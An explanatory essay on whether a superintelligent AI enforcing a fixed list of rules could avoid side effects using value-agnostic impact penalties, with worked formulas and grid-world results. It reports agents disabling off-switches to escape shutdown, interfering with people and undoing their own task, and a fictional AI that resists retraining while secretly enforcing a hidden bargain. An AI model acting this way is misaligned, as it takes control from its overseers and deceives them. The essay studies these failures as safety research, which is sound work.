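# Side-effect avoidance by a superintelligent rule enforcer

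## What a rule enforcer does and what counts as a side effect

A rule enforcer is an AI whose only task is to stop anyone, anywhere, from breaking any of a short, fixed list of rules. The rules might forbid a class of weapon, or the training of AI systems above a certain size. The enforcer otherwise leaves people to live as they please. The idea appeals to people who believe both that some technologies will become too dangerous and too easy to build for governments to contain, and that nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything) that can be trusted with a bigger job.

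An AI powerful enough to enforce a rule on the whole world can change many things besides the one its builders had in mind. A side effect is any change the enforcer causes that is not part of stopping a breach or needed to stop one. To limit side effects, AI safety researchers have proposed impact measures, which are formulas that score how much an action changes the world. The designer subtracts this score from the reward the AI earns for its task. The open question is whether an enforcer with this penalty could keep its side effects small without a model of what humans care about.

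### The AI Nanny and the AI police

The best-known precursor of the rule enforcer is the AI Nanny. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed it as a way to gain time if technology keeps accelerating towards a Singularity, a point past which machine intelligence drives change faster than people can follow, while nobody knows how to make it turn out well. The Nanny would exceed human intelligence by roughly as much as humans exceed apes. It would use worldwide surveillance systems, both online and physical, and control a huge number of robots, with connections to building systems, robot factories and self-driving cars. It would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is arbitrary. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, left the length of the delay more open, since such a system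 might hold off the Singularity permanently or only until people understand how to bring it about safely.

This Nanny has to do far more than enforce rules. One of its preprogrammed goals, preventing technologies that would threaten its other goals, is a ban on other people's activities. But it must also help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and be reluctant to take actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance. Those clauses depend heavily on an understanding of people. Without them, but with the ban, the design would be close to a rule enforcer. Goertzel did not present even the full design as safe. In the article, he answers only "Oops" to the worry that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody could undo it.

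Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* limits the proposal differently, by avoiding superintelligence altogether and relying on narrow AI, meaning systems that beat humans only within limited fields. The result is an "AI Police" meant to prevent dangerous AI research anywhere in the world. It would find the researchers and companies capable of such work, place monitoring tools in every research centre that might do it, and look for early signs of danger. Turchin's model is New Orleans, where the police used Palantir software to identify potential criminals by their social network activity and then watched them more closely. Turchin remarks that intelligence agencies already do all this, but that the AI police would have no blind spots. The plan requires one power to gain an advantage over all others first. Turchin says the plan is not a recommendation, calls it potentially immoral, and names world war,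 totalitarian government and corruption as its likely failures.

### What recent proposals would leave to an AI

Proposals to hold back AI itself have since become common. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for a verified slowdown between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) sets out the institute's draft treaty, under which states would gather AI chips into monitored clusters. The treaty would require monitoring of any training run that uses more than 10²² arithmetic operations and ban any that uses more than 10²⁴, which is the sort of rule an enforcer could work from.

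People and states do most of the enforcing in these plans, but AI systems do some of it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on advanced AI research. In some of them, an AI reads all the code at high-risk laboratories and reports only what is relevant to the ban, or classifiers scan users' prompts to AI models and the models' responses. Human inspectors would follow up when a scan found something. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a smaller role, in which AI agents restrict only their own actions, following their principals' instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty.

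The closest example of a full rule enforcer is fictional. In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, an American and a Chinese superintelligence jointly design a third system, Consensus-1. Its main goal is to enforce a treaty between the two countries, and this goal takes priority over any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Both countries also replace their chips with ones that can only run AIs that obey the treaty. But the public treaty is a decoy, and Consensus-1 actually enforces a private bargain between the two superintelligences, one of which does not care about humans. AI 2027 does not recommend this ending.

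### Four kinds of act

Enforcement consists of watching for breaches, deterring people from attempting them, blocking the attempts they make, and disabling what they have already built. Each involves the effect that the rule's authors want, the means needed to achieve it, and further changes they didn't ask for.

Monitoring is intended to let the enforcer learn of a breach in time to act. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that no declared chip leaves the building. These measures would catch a smuggler but miss a researcher who does forbidden work on declared chips, so the paper also considers classifiers that read the content of all AI use. Such classifiers give high confidence only if they cover virtually every relevant cluster, which means they would also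 read everybody's medical questions and love letters. The paper warns that without safeguards, tools of this kind could serve political repression and leak secrets. It is less clear whether reading private material counts as a side effect. If no narrower filter would catch the breach, the reading is necessary to stop it, and the definition classes it as a means, however much people mind.

Deterrence uses a credible threat to make fewer people try to break a rule. Scher's speculative, informal guess is that criminalising advanced AI research would reduce effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of the earlier level. People whose permitted work resembles the banned research would also have reason to stop, and Scher lists damage to unrestricted research among the risks of badly designed restrictions. The stakes are higher between states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines a regime in which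 countries threaten to sabotage one another's superintelligence projects, and objects that the threat invites military escalation. If the projects became hard enough to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

Blocking makes an attempt fail. Scher's example is a chip that runs only approved models. Nobody can easily rule out that a given model could do forbidden research, so Scher leans towards listing permitted models rather than banned ones. Controlling the hardware this way has the intended effect of stopping dangerous models from running. The side effect is that harmless models can't run either until an official approves them. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, explains why this is worse for AI than for older arms control. The same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons, whereas sarin has no civilian use. An enforcer can therefore remove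 all sarin and disturb very little else.

Disabling ends a capability that already exists. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction", includes a case that its designers worked out with side effects in mind. If the plan's deal between the powers collapses, the computing capacity built under it gets destroyed. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the two could build the data centres in third countries, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would not kill anyone or start a world war. The intended effect is to stop the chips, and the means is a switch or a strike. Careful siting prevents deaths from the strike and escalation, but it does not protect a hospital that runs its software on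 those chips.

### Whether a safe enforcer needs to know human values

Any reader can see that the hospital matters and the cooler air above a dead data centre does not, but an enforcer with only a list of rules has no basis for telling the two apart. A long-running dispute about the Nanny concerns this problem.

Goertzel thought a Nanny would be significantly easier to build than a friendly AI, then the term for a superintelligence that respects human values and continues to do so as it improves itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed in a 2012 paper. According to a summary on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, they argued that programming a safe Nanny will require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a friendly AI.

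Some of the reasoning had already appeared in the comments under Althaus (2011), *LINK*, a post that brought Goertzel's article to the same forum. Vladimir Nesov thought the Nanny would be even harder to build than a friendly AI, because all the usual difficulties apply and its builders also require it to fulfil one specific wish. Another commenter, jimrandomh, agreed that capping the AI's intelligence was a sensible safeguard during testing, but argued that a capped AI with full control of the world would still pose most of the danger. Its goals can drift even if it never rewrites itself, because the world changes and its definitions may no longer fit. (A ban that counts training operations may fail to prevent what it was meant to prevent once people find another way to make AI.) jimrandomh also criticized the rule against actions that most people would oppose, because people's objections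 depend on how an action is presented, and an AI could split an ugly plan into pieces that look innocent.

Turchin accepted the point and cited Muehlhauser and Salamon as the reason to keep superintelligence out of the design. Goertzel partly answered it by arguing that keeping goals fixed through radical self-improvement is a deep philosophical problem, but that a Nanny with a strong inhibition against rapid self-improvement mostly avoids it, leaving a very large engineering task. That seems a fair answer about goal stability, but it does not help with side effects, because an enforcer with fixed goals that cover only breaches still has no reason to spare the hospital.

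A general penalty on impact might give the enforcer a reason to avoid side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted agents to avoid side effects without a designer having to list every possible disruption. One of their examples is a small act of disabling, in which an agent tasked with eliminating a computer virus should not delete files unnecessarily. Ideally, nobody would have to teach the agent what files mean to their owners. Deleting files would reduce the agent's reward because it changes the world, so the agent would look for a way to remove the virus without deleting them.

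An impact measure of this sort is value-agnostic if its definition uses no information about what humans want or care about. The term applies only to the penalty, since the rules reflect human values about what to ban and what to permit. Krakovna and colleagues do not claim to have solved the whole problem, and they tested their agents in simple grid worlds. But if a value-agnostic penalty did work for a superintelligent enforcer, its builders would need far less than Muehlhauser and Salamon thought necessary.

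### The general form of an impact penalty

Impact measures belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns which actions earn it reward. A state is a complete description of the agent's world at one moment. For an enforcer, it would include where every chip is and what each one is computing. At each step the agent takes an action and the world moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. Doing nothing is also an action, and has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, such as 1 for every day without a breach.

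Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks them at each step, so with a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps ahead is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, now. The value of a state is the largest total discounted reward that an agent can expect to collect from that state onwards. This value depends on what the agent is rewarded for. A world in which every AI chip is scrap has a high value for an agent rewarded for days without forbidden training, and a very low value for an agent that needs chips to design medicines.

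With an impact penalty, Krakovna and colleagues give the agent this total at every step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

The first term, r, is the task reward for taking action a in state s at step t. The rest is the penalty, which consists of the penalty weight β, the deviation measure d, and the baseline s′.

The penalty weight sets how much impact counts against success at the task. Krakovna and colleagues give the examples of an agent that can save a little time crossing a room by walking into a vase, and an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both breakages are irreversible, but only the vase is a side effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either breakage is a deviation of 0.5, the shortcut is worth 0.1 and the omelette is worth 10. At a weight of 1, the penalty for each breakage is 0.5, so the agent walks round the vase but breaks the eggs.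 At a weight of 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.05 and the agent takes the shortcut. At a weight of 30, it rises to 15 and the agent doesn't make the omelette. The formula doesn't mark the eggs as intended, and the agent breaks them only when the reward is large enough. Similarly, for an enforcer to shut down a data centre, its reward for stopping a breach has to outweigh the penalty for a very large deviation.

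The deviation measure turns the difference between two states into a number. The two leading candidates are relative reachability, which averages how much harder other states have become to reach, and attainable utility preservation (AUP), which tracks changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals.

The baseline is the state of the world that the formula compares with the result of an action. The designer has to choose this baseline. It could be the world as it was when the enforcer was switched on, or the world as it would be now if the enforcer had done nothing.

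## What the enforcer's actions are compared with

### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started work. This works well in an empty room, because if a vase was intact at the start and is now broken, only the agent can have broken it. But the penalty is the same whoever made the change. If other people use the room, the agent is also penalized for the changes they make, and it can reduce its penalty by stopping them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

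Krakovna and colleagues tested for it in a grid world called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi through a restaurant, moving one square after each action the agent takes. If the dish reaches the end, a customer eats the sushi. The agent earns 50 points for getting to a goal square elsewhere in the room. A route that knocks the dish off the belt takes as many steps as one that leaves it alone, so the task gives the agent no reason to touch the food. The agents were simple even for the time, each learning a table of values over 10,000 practice runs. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds (repeats that differ only in their random numbers) and scaled them so that 1 was the best possible behaviour and 0 was taking the sushi.

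An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or AUP scored 0, worse than with no penalty. An agent penalized using a cruder measure, based only on whether it could still return to the starting state, left the sushi alone, but only because the penalty had no influence. The agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

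An enforcer with this baseline would be penalised for lawful change anywhere on Earth. People build railways, close factories, change religion and die, and all of this takes the world further from its state on launch day. None of it breaks a rule, so the enforcer's task gives it no reason to step in. But the sushi agent's task gave it no reason either, and it still interfered because doing so took no extra effort. An enforcer with sensors and robots everywhere could also interfere with little effort, and the longer it ran, the more change it would have to hold back. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), the paper that introduced AUP, points out that this baseline can penalise even the movement of a clock's hands.

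### Inaction since the start

The inaction baseline is a prediction of what the world would be like now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. In Sushi, every penalty with this baseline scored close to 1. A variant supposes that nobody ever switched the enforcer on, which matters once people react to its mere existence.

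A problem arises when the agent's task is to prevent something. In a second grid world, Vase, a belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The run lasts 20 steps. The agent should move the vase and then stay put. But the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent loses points for it at every remaining step. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is 1 point per step. An agent that rescues the vase at step 2 and leaves it off the belt loses 18 points and finishes with 32. If it puts the vase back on the belt three steps later, it loses only about 3 points and finishes with about 47.

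Krakovna and colleagues found this behaviour, which they call offsetting. With the inaction baseline, an agent penalised by the discounted form of relative reachability scored 0 in Vase, and one penalised by the usual form of AUP also put the vase back, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Some versions of relative reachability did not cause offsetting. They ignored how long it takes to reach a state and counted only losses, so moving the vase brought no penalty, since the agent could always put it back. The agent therefore had no reason to undo the rescue.

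This fault is very serious in a rule enforcer. Suppose the enforcer earns a reward for each breach it stops. It seizes a shipment of smuggled chips, collects the reward, and then returns the chips to the smugglers, because in the baseline the smugglers have them. The versions that avoided this fault in Vase have another problem. They would not penalize a seizure that the enforcer could reverse, but they would penalize destroying the chips, so the enforcer would have a reason to keep every captured banned weapon in working order.

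The inaction baseline also becomes less like the actual world over time. After twenty years of a ban, people have built careers and industries around it, while the baseline is a guess about a world in which the ban never took hold. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) warn that an agent that tries to reverse changes from long ago may do severe harm, because other people have since made decisions that depend on those changes.

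### Inaction for a single step

Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline to remove offsetting. This baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, with everything before that action unchanged. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent is no longer penalized for having saved it. The enforcer doesn't return the smugglers' chips either, because returning them would be a new change. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so the enforcer has no reason to hold back the railway.

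Turner and colleagues think each baseline rests on an assumption about the world. The starting state fits if the world was in good order when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline fits if the processes already running at that point would have put the world in order. Stepwise inaction fits if people and nature keep adjusting to what the agent does, which is the most realistic of these assumptions for an enforcer that people have to live with for decades.

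However, a comparison only one step ahead misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. When it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent is never penalized. The standard fix is an inaction rollout. The agent compares the future it predicts if it takes the action and then does nothing more with the future it predicts if it does nothing from the outset.

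Turner and colleagues give an example in which the difference is large. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The penalty depends on how much reward the agent could still collect if it received 1 for every step it stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. The agent can attain all 250 if it disables the switch now, or 249 if it waits one step and then disables it. A comparison one step ahead therefore gives a penalty of 1 for escaping shutdown. A rollout gives a much larger penalty because it compares escaping with continuing to wait until shutdown. In their experiments, the version of AUP without rollouts disabled the switch, and the version that looked nine steps ahead did not.

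That second version passed all five of their small tests. A variant with the starting state as baseline failed the interference test by stopping a pallet that was moving towards a person, and a variant with the inaction baseline failed the offsetting test. Krakovna and colleagues added stepwise inaction when they revised their own paper, and every penalty they combined it with did well in both Sushi and Vase.

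Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that rollouts assume the agent does nothing after its one action, so it can't take its later steps into account. If an enforcer stopped a cargo ship for an hour's inspection, the rollout would show a future in which it never releases the ship. Acts that take several steps would therefore look more destructive than they are. Lindner and colleagues suggest predicting what the agent would actually do next, but Naiff and Goel note that judging whole plans allows offsetting again within the length of the plan.

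### Closing the door again

Offsetting an earlier action is sometimes good behaviour. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent should close the door behind it to offset the effect of opening it.

Stepwise inaction gives the agent no reason to close the door. When the agent opens the door, it receives a penalty for the broken vase that the rollout predicts. It receives this penalty whether or not it plans to close the door, because in the rollout it does nothing after opening it. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent receives no further penalty for walking away. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly, because the door is shut and the vase is whole in a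 world where the agent never acted.

Many enforcement actions raise the same problem as the door. Suppose the enforcer cuts the power to a district for ten minutes to stop a forbidden training run. With stepwise inaction, it is penalized for a permanent blackout when it cuts the power, and the blackout then becomes the baseline. Restoring the power does not reduce that penalty and may even count as a new impact. With the inaction baseline, the enforcer would restore the power, but it might also restart the training run.

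According to the 2020 paper, the agent should offset an effect only if it isn't part of the task's goal. The agent should close the door it opened to get to the shop, but it should not break the vase after saving it from the belt, because saving the vase was the goal. Krakovna and colleagues propose going back to the inaction baseline and designing the task reward so that the agent loses reward if it undoes the task. If the agent earns a point for every step at which the vase is whole, rather than a single reward for lifting it, then it gives up points by breaking the vase.

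An enforcer that gets a reward of 1 for every day without a breach already has a reward of this sort, so the proposal suits it better than it suits most agents. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. One is that many tasks have no clear finished state for the designer to reward, which matters least here because "no breach today" is fairly clear. Another, which applies fully to the enforcer, is that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of keeping that work in place. If the reward for a day without a breach is large enough to stop the enforcer from handing back the smuggled chips, it may also outweigh the penalty for leaving the district dark. The third is that an agent with a steady reward has a reason to avoid being switched off, and an enforcer's reward would never end.

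They would prefer a baseline that uses cause and effect. With a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which, the designer could bar the agent from interfering with the effects of the completed task but let it undo its other effects. The enforcer would then be allowed to turn the lights back on but not to interfere with the failed training run. But they could describe this only for tasks with a definite goal state, and left the general case open. For an enforcer, the designer would also need a causal graph of nearly everything.

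### Filtering future tasks

The 2020 paper also contains a method that clearly shows the role of the baseline. It assumes that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else. For example, if the agent breaks a vase, it can't later put flowers in it. So at each step the agent earns extra reward for how well it could carry out a future task. The method chooses the task by picking a state for the agent to reach, at random from all possible states of the world, so no one has to list what people want.

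On its own, this makes the agent possessive. If a person is eating, every future task that involves the food will soon be impossible, and the agent gains by taking the food away. To prevent this, the method runs an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real one is paid only when both have finished. In a world without chance, if the real agent needs n steps and the idle one needs n′, the task is worth

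$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$$

where γ is the discount factor. Take γ as 0.9 and suppose the idle agent needs 5 steps. If the real agent needs 8, the task is worth 0.9⁸, or 0.43. If it needs 5, the task is worth 0.59, and it is still worth 0.59 if the real agent needs only 3. If the idle agent could never do the task, it is worth nothing. The real agent thus loses by making a task harder than it would have been, and gains nothing by keeping alive a task that was going to become impossible anyway.

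This provably removes interference. The larger of n and n′ is never smaller than n′, so no plan can earn more on any future task than doing nothing would, and only the main task can give the agent a reason to act. In Sushi, an agent with the future-task reward but no idle twin took the dish in every run, while with the twin it went straight to the goal. A version that estimated the rewards with a small neural network interfered 0.64 times per run without the twin and 0.05 times with it. This version was less reliable at avoiding side effects. In the hardest puzzle, where the agent has to get past three boxes to collect three coins, it still caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent without the future-task reward.

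Chance complicates the proof. Suppose a person who comes into the room knocks over a vase on one visit in ten. The agent shouldn't restrain the person on the visit when they would knock it over, and it shouldn't break the vase on the other nine. Its actions must therefore be compared with what the person would have done on that particular visit, not with an average over all ten. Researchers can do this in a simulator by fixing the random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do so anywhere else.

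Lindner and colleagues recommend almost the reverse. They argue that in a chaotic world, any single imagined history soon differs from the real one in countless ways unrelated to harm, so it would be better to compare probabilities averaged over outside disturbances. A planet-wide enforcer seems to need both kinds of comparison. Every movement it makes alters next month's weather, which favours averaging. But with an averaged baseline, it would be penalised whenever people lawfully did something unlikely, and it could avoid the penalty by stopping them.

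### When doing nothing lets the rule lapse

Both inaction baselines work best when doing nothing is harmless, as it usually is for a cleaning robot. Lindner and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent driving a car on a motorway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. The stepwise inaction baseline does worst here, because it compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that moment. Comparing with inaction from the start doesn't always help, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving.

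Enforcement is like driving in that stopping partway has consequences of its own. A cleaning robot that stops halfway leaves a half-clean floor, but an enforcer that stops leaves the rule unenforced, because any human inspectors it replaced are gone. The baseline at every step is therefore a world in which the rule has lapsed, and everything the ban prevents counts as the enforcer's impact. Turner and colleagues liked stepwise inaction partly because it penalizes each effect only once, but an enforcer has to keep acting, and each day of enforcement is a new deviation from inaction that is penalized again.

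Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy they know to be safe to use as the baseline, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. They think finding safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control is an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties there.

### When the baseline is a catastrophe

A lapse in enforcement may be tolerable if the rule bans something merely harmful, but some breaches might kill everyone. Suppose a laboratory is hours away from finishing a forbidden AI that would do so. The enforcer can cut the power to the racks training the AI, or to the whole data centre, which also runs a nearby hospital's software. If it does nothing, everyone dies, including the hospital's staff and patients. Compared with that outcome, cutting off the hospital causes no loss, so a penalty that counts only losses gives the enforcer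 no reason to spare it. A penalty that counts every difference from that outcome would favour the wider shutdown, because a working hospital is one more difference.

Krakovna and colleagues noticed a small version of this in their first paper. In their example, an agent is driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any point would lead to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. They proposed using a better default, such as following the road, but admitted that one is hard to define without reference to the task.

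The 2020 paper defends the principle behind the baseline. The default may have bad outcomes, but the agent doesn't cause them, so they are not its side effects. This is right about the catastrophe, but it doesn't settle the case of the hospital, because the catastrophe never came and the enforcer alone cut the hospital off. The future-task method has the same gap for the same reason that it avoids interference. In the idle twin's world the catastrophe has happened, so the twin can complete hardly any task that involves people, and the real agent gets no credit for keeping those tasks possible.

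Stepwise inaction helps somewhat. Once the forbidden AI is gone, the next step's baseline is the world without it, so any further damage is penalized in full. But the enforcer could do the damage first. While the forbidden AI is still hours from completion, both rollouts end in everybody's death, so cutting off the hospital counts as the loss of only a few hours' service. The enforcer can then stop the AI in the following step. If many groups are ready to break the rule as soon as enforcement lapses, both rollouts also end in everybody's death on ordinary days, because the enforcer does nothing after the first step in either one. If the catastrophe would come thirty days after a lapse, closing a hospital permanently is penalized only as much as closing it for thirty days.

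The starting state baseline doesn't have this weakness. The hospital was there on launch day, so its loss counts in full. But this baseline would also make the enforcer stop people from building railways.

Another possibility is to stop comparing the outcome with what would have happened anyway. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts a counterfactual definition of harm, under which a decision harms a person who would have been better off without it, with a causal definition, under which a decision harms a person if it causes the harm. An impact measure with an inaction baseline resembles the counterfactual definition. The causal definition would probably count the hospital's closure as harm, because cutting the power caused it. But the formal version in that paper depends on a variable that records whether a situation is good or bad, and on a reference decision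 with a harmless outcome. Someone therefore has to define "harmless", which a value-agnostic measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Baselines since 2021

Lindner and colleagues wrote in 2021 of a "crucial need for a new baseline", but later work has mostly reused the old ones. Naiff and Goel reviewed the same three in 2023 and found shortcomings in each. They thought a compromise might work, in which the agent cleans up after itself over a short period and leaves older changes alone. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares the same options and adopts stepwise inaction.

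*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that a certain kind of agent, which has an AUP penalty as one of its five goals, will defer to people and leave its off-switch working. The penalty compares each action with a symbolic inaction that the agent can't take and that leaves the world exactly as it is. This assumption is convenient for a proof, but in a world that changes by itself it would probably bring back the sushi problem at each step, because any change that people made during the step would count as a departure from the unchanged world.

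Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also compare the agent's performance with what happens if nobody deploys it. They score outcomes by human preferences and call the agent's performance detrimental if it falls below that reference. This seems a reasonable test of whether to deploy a system at all. But if everyone would die without the enforcer, it could destroy a continent while saving the rest of the world and still score above the reference.

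People can also write the baseline themselves. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a kind of insurance for AI agents that handle emails, payments and databases. Each action with outside consequences carries a charge based on how much riskier it is than a safe default. A contract fixes the default in advance, so the operator can't choose it after seeing the charge. The default for sending an email is to save a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is to log the proposed deletion without carrying it out.

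The equivalent for an enforcer might be to report the breach to human inspectors and wait. With the forbidden AI hours away, that default would again lead to catastrophe. A useful default would have to stop the breach in the least destructive way known. The hospital would then be open in the baseline, so the enforcer would be penalized for closing it. This looks like the most promising fix, but a superintelligence would think of acts that no contract lists. The people writing the defaults would also have to decide which ways of stopping a breach are the least destructive, which depends on what people care about.

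## How the measures score a change: relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

The two leading deviation measures score a change by comparing what the agent can still do from the actual state with what it could have done from the baseline. Researchers developed both measures between 2018 and 2020, using agents that are tiny by today's standards, and the formulas have changed little since.

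### Unreachability

A cruder measure scores a change by how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. To make this exact, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x:

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;\,y)}\right]$$

Here π is a policy, a rule that fixes the agent's action in every state. N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under that policy, 𝔼 is the average over chance outcomes, and the maximum is over all policies. The discount factor γᵣ makes distant states count as less reachable, as the ordinary discount factor shrinks later rewards. The agent's current state has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never reach has 0. If γᵣ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the probability that the agent ever reaches y under the best policy.

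The unreachability of the baseline s′ from the actual state s is then

$$d_{UR}(s; s') = 1 - R(s; s')$$

With γᵣ at 1, the agent loses reward only for changes it can't undo. With γᵣ below 1, it also loses a little for changes it could undo with some effort.

Any irreversible change raises this score to its maximum of 1. An agent that breaks one vase can never get back to the baseline, so it scores 1, and it still scores 1 after breaking ninety-nine more. An agent whose task needs one irreversible act therefore has no reason to avoid others. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot making an omelette would receive the same score for cracking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire. Similarly, once a rule enforcer had destroyed its first banned weapon, flattening the surrounding town would not raise its score.

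Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the fault in a grid world called Box, where a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back from there. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move, so without a penalty it takes the short route. An unreachability penalty doesn't change this, because pushing the box to the right is also irreversible in a strict sense. After pushing the box back, the agent is on the other side of it, so the exact original arrangement can't be restored. The measure therefore gives both routes the maximum score, and the agent still takes the shorter one. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the box in the corner, agents with this penalty scored 0 with every baseline.

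### Relative reachability

The remedy is to look at every state the agent might have reached, and not only at the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

The sum runs over S, the set of all states the world could be in. For each state, the formula takes how easily the agent could have reached it from the baseline and subtracts how easily the agent can reach it now. A positive difference is a loss, and taking the maximum with 0 sets any gain to 0. Dividing by |S|, the number of states, gives the average loss, which is between 0 and 1.

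In the Box environment, pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, while pushing it to the right makes far fewer states unreachable. Agents with relative reachability and agents with AUP both took the longer route and came close to a perfect score with all three baselines.

The paper's appendix gives the example of a room with two vases, which has four possible states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. An agent that has broken nothing can reach all four. Breaking the first vase makes two of them unreachable, so with γᵣ at 1 the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Breaking both makes three unreachable, so the score is 0.75.

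The measure works less well when there are many vases. With a hundred, the room has 2¹⁰⁰ states, and each breakage halves the number the agent can still reach. Breaking one vase scores 0.5 and breaking ten scores 0.999, so breaking all hundred scores barely more than breaking ten and less than twice as much as breaking one. With the stepwise inaction baseline, each breakage scores half as much as the one before it, so an enforcer that had already made a few irreversible changes would be penalized very little for the next. This happens because the formula gives all states equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues note that people value some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state a weight learned from human feedback. That would probably fix the problem, but the measure would no longer be value-agnostic.

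Why should a loss of reachable states matter to anyone? The 2020 paper supplies a reason, since in a world without chance its future-task method and relative reachability give the agent the same incentives. Suppose the idle twin needs n′ steps to reach some state and the real agent needs n. Relative reachability subtracts

$$\max(0,\, \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n}) = \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$$

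The first term on the right depends only on the twin, so the real agent can't affect it. The second equals the reward the future-task method gives. Relative reachability therefore estimates how much worse the agent would do if someone next asked it to bring about a randomly chosen state.

The exact formula for relative reachability needs the reachability of every state from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues say is intractable in anything more complex than a grid world. They suggest using a sample of representative states instead. In a large world the agent would also almost never reach exactly a given state, so they offer a variant that gives partial credit for reaching a similar one. This variant needs a definition of similarity, and one based on where most of the atoms are would treat a hospital with living patients and one with dead patients as nearly the same state.

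### Attainable utility preservation

Turner proposed AUP in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, partly to avoid having to describe and compare states of the world. AUP uses goals instead. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each of them a reward function Rᵢ that the agent could in principle pursue. For each goal, the agent estimates a number Q(s, a). This is the total discounted reward it could collect for that goal if it took action a now and from then on pursued nothing else. Doing nothing is the action ∅. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues define the penalty as

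$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i} \big| Q_{R_i}(s, a) - Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing) \big|$$

The vertical bars turn every difference into a positive number, so gains count as well as losses. The agent then divides the penalty by a scaling term, which is everything it could attain on the auxiliary goals if it did nothing now:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i} Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing)$$

The reward the agent actually pursues is

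$$R_{AUP} = R - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}$$

where R is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent has two auxiliary goals. If it does nothing now, it could still collect 10 on the first and 6 on the second. If it takes a certain action, it could collect 7 and 8. The penalty is the sum of the two changes, 3 + 2 = 5, and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16, so the ratio is about 0.31. With a weight of 0.67, the action lowers the agent's task reward by about 0.21.

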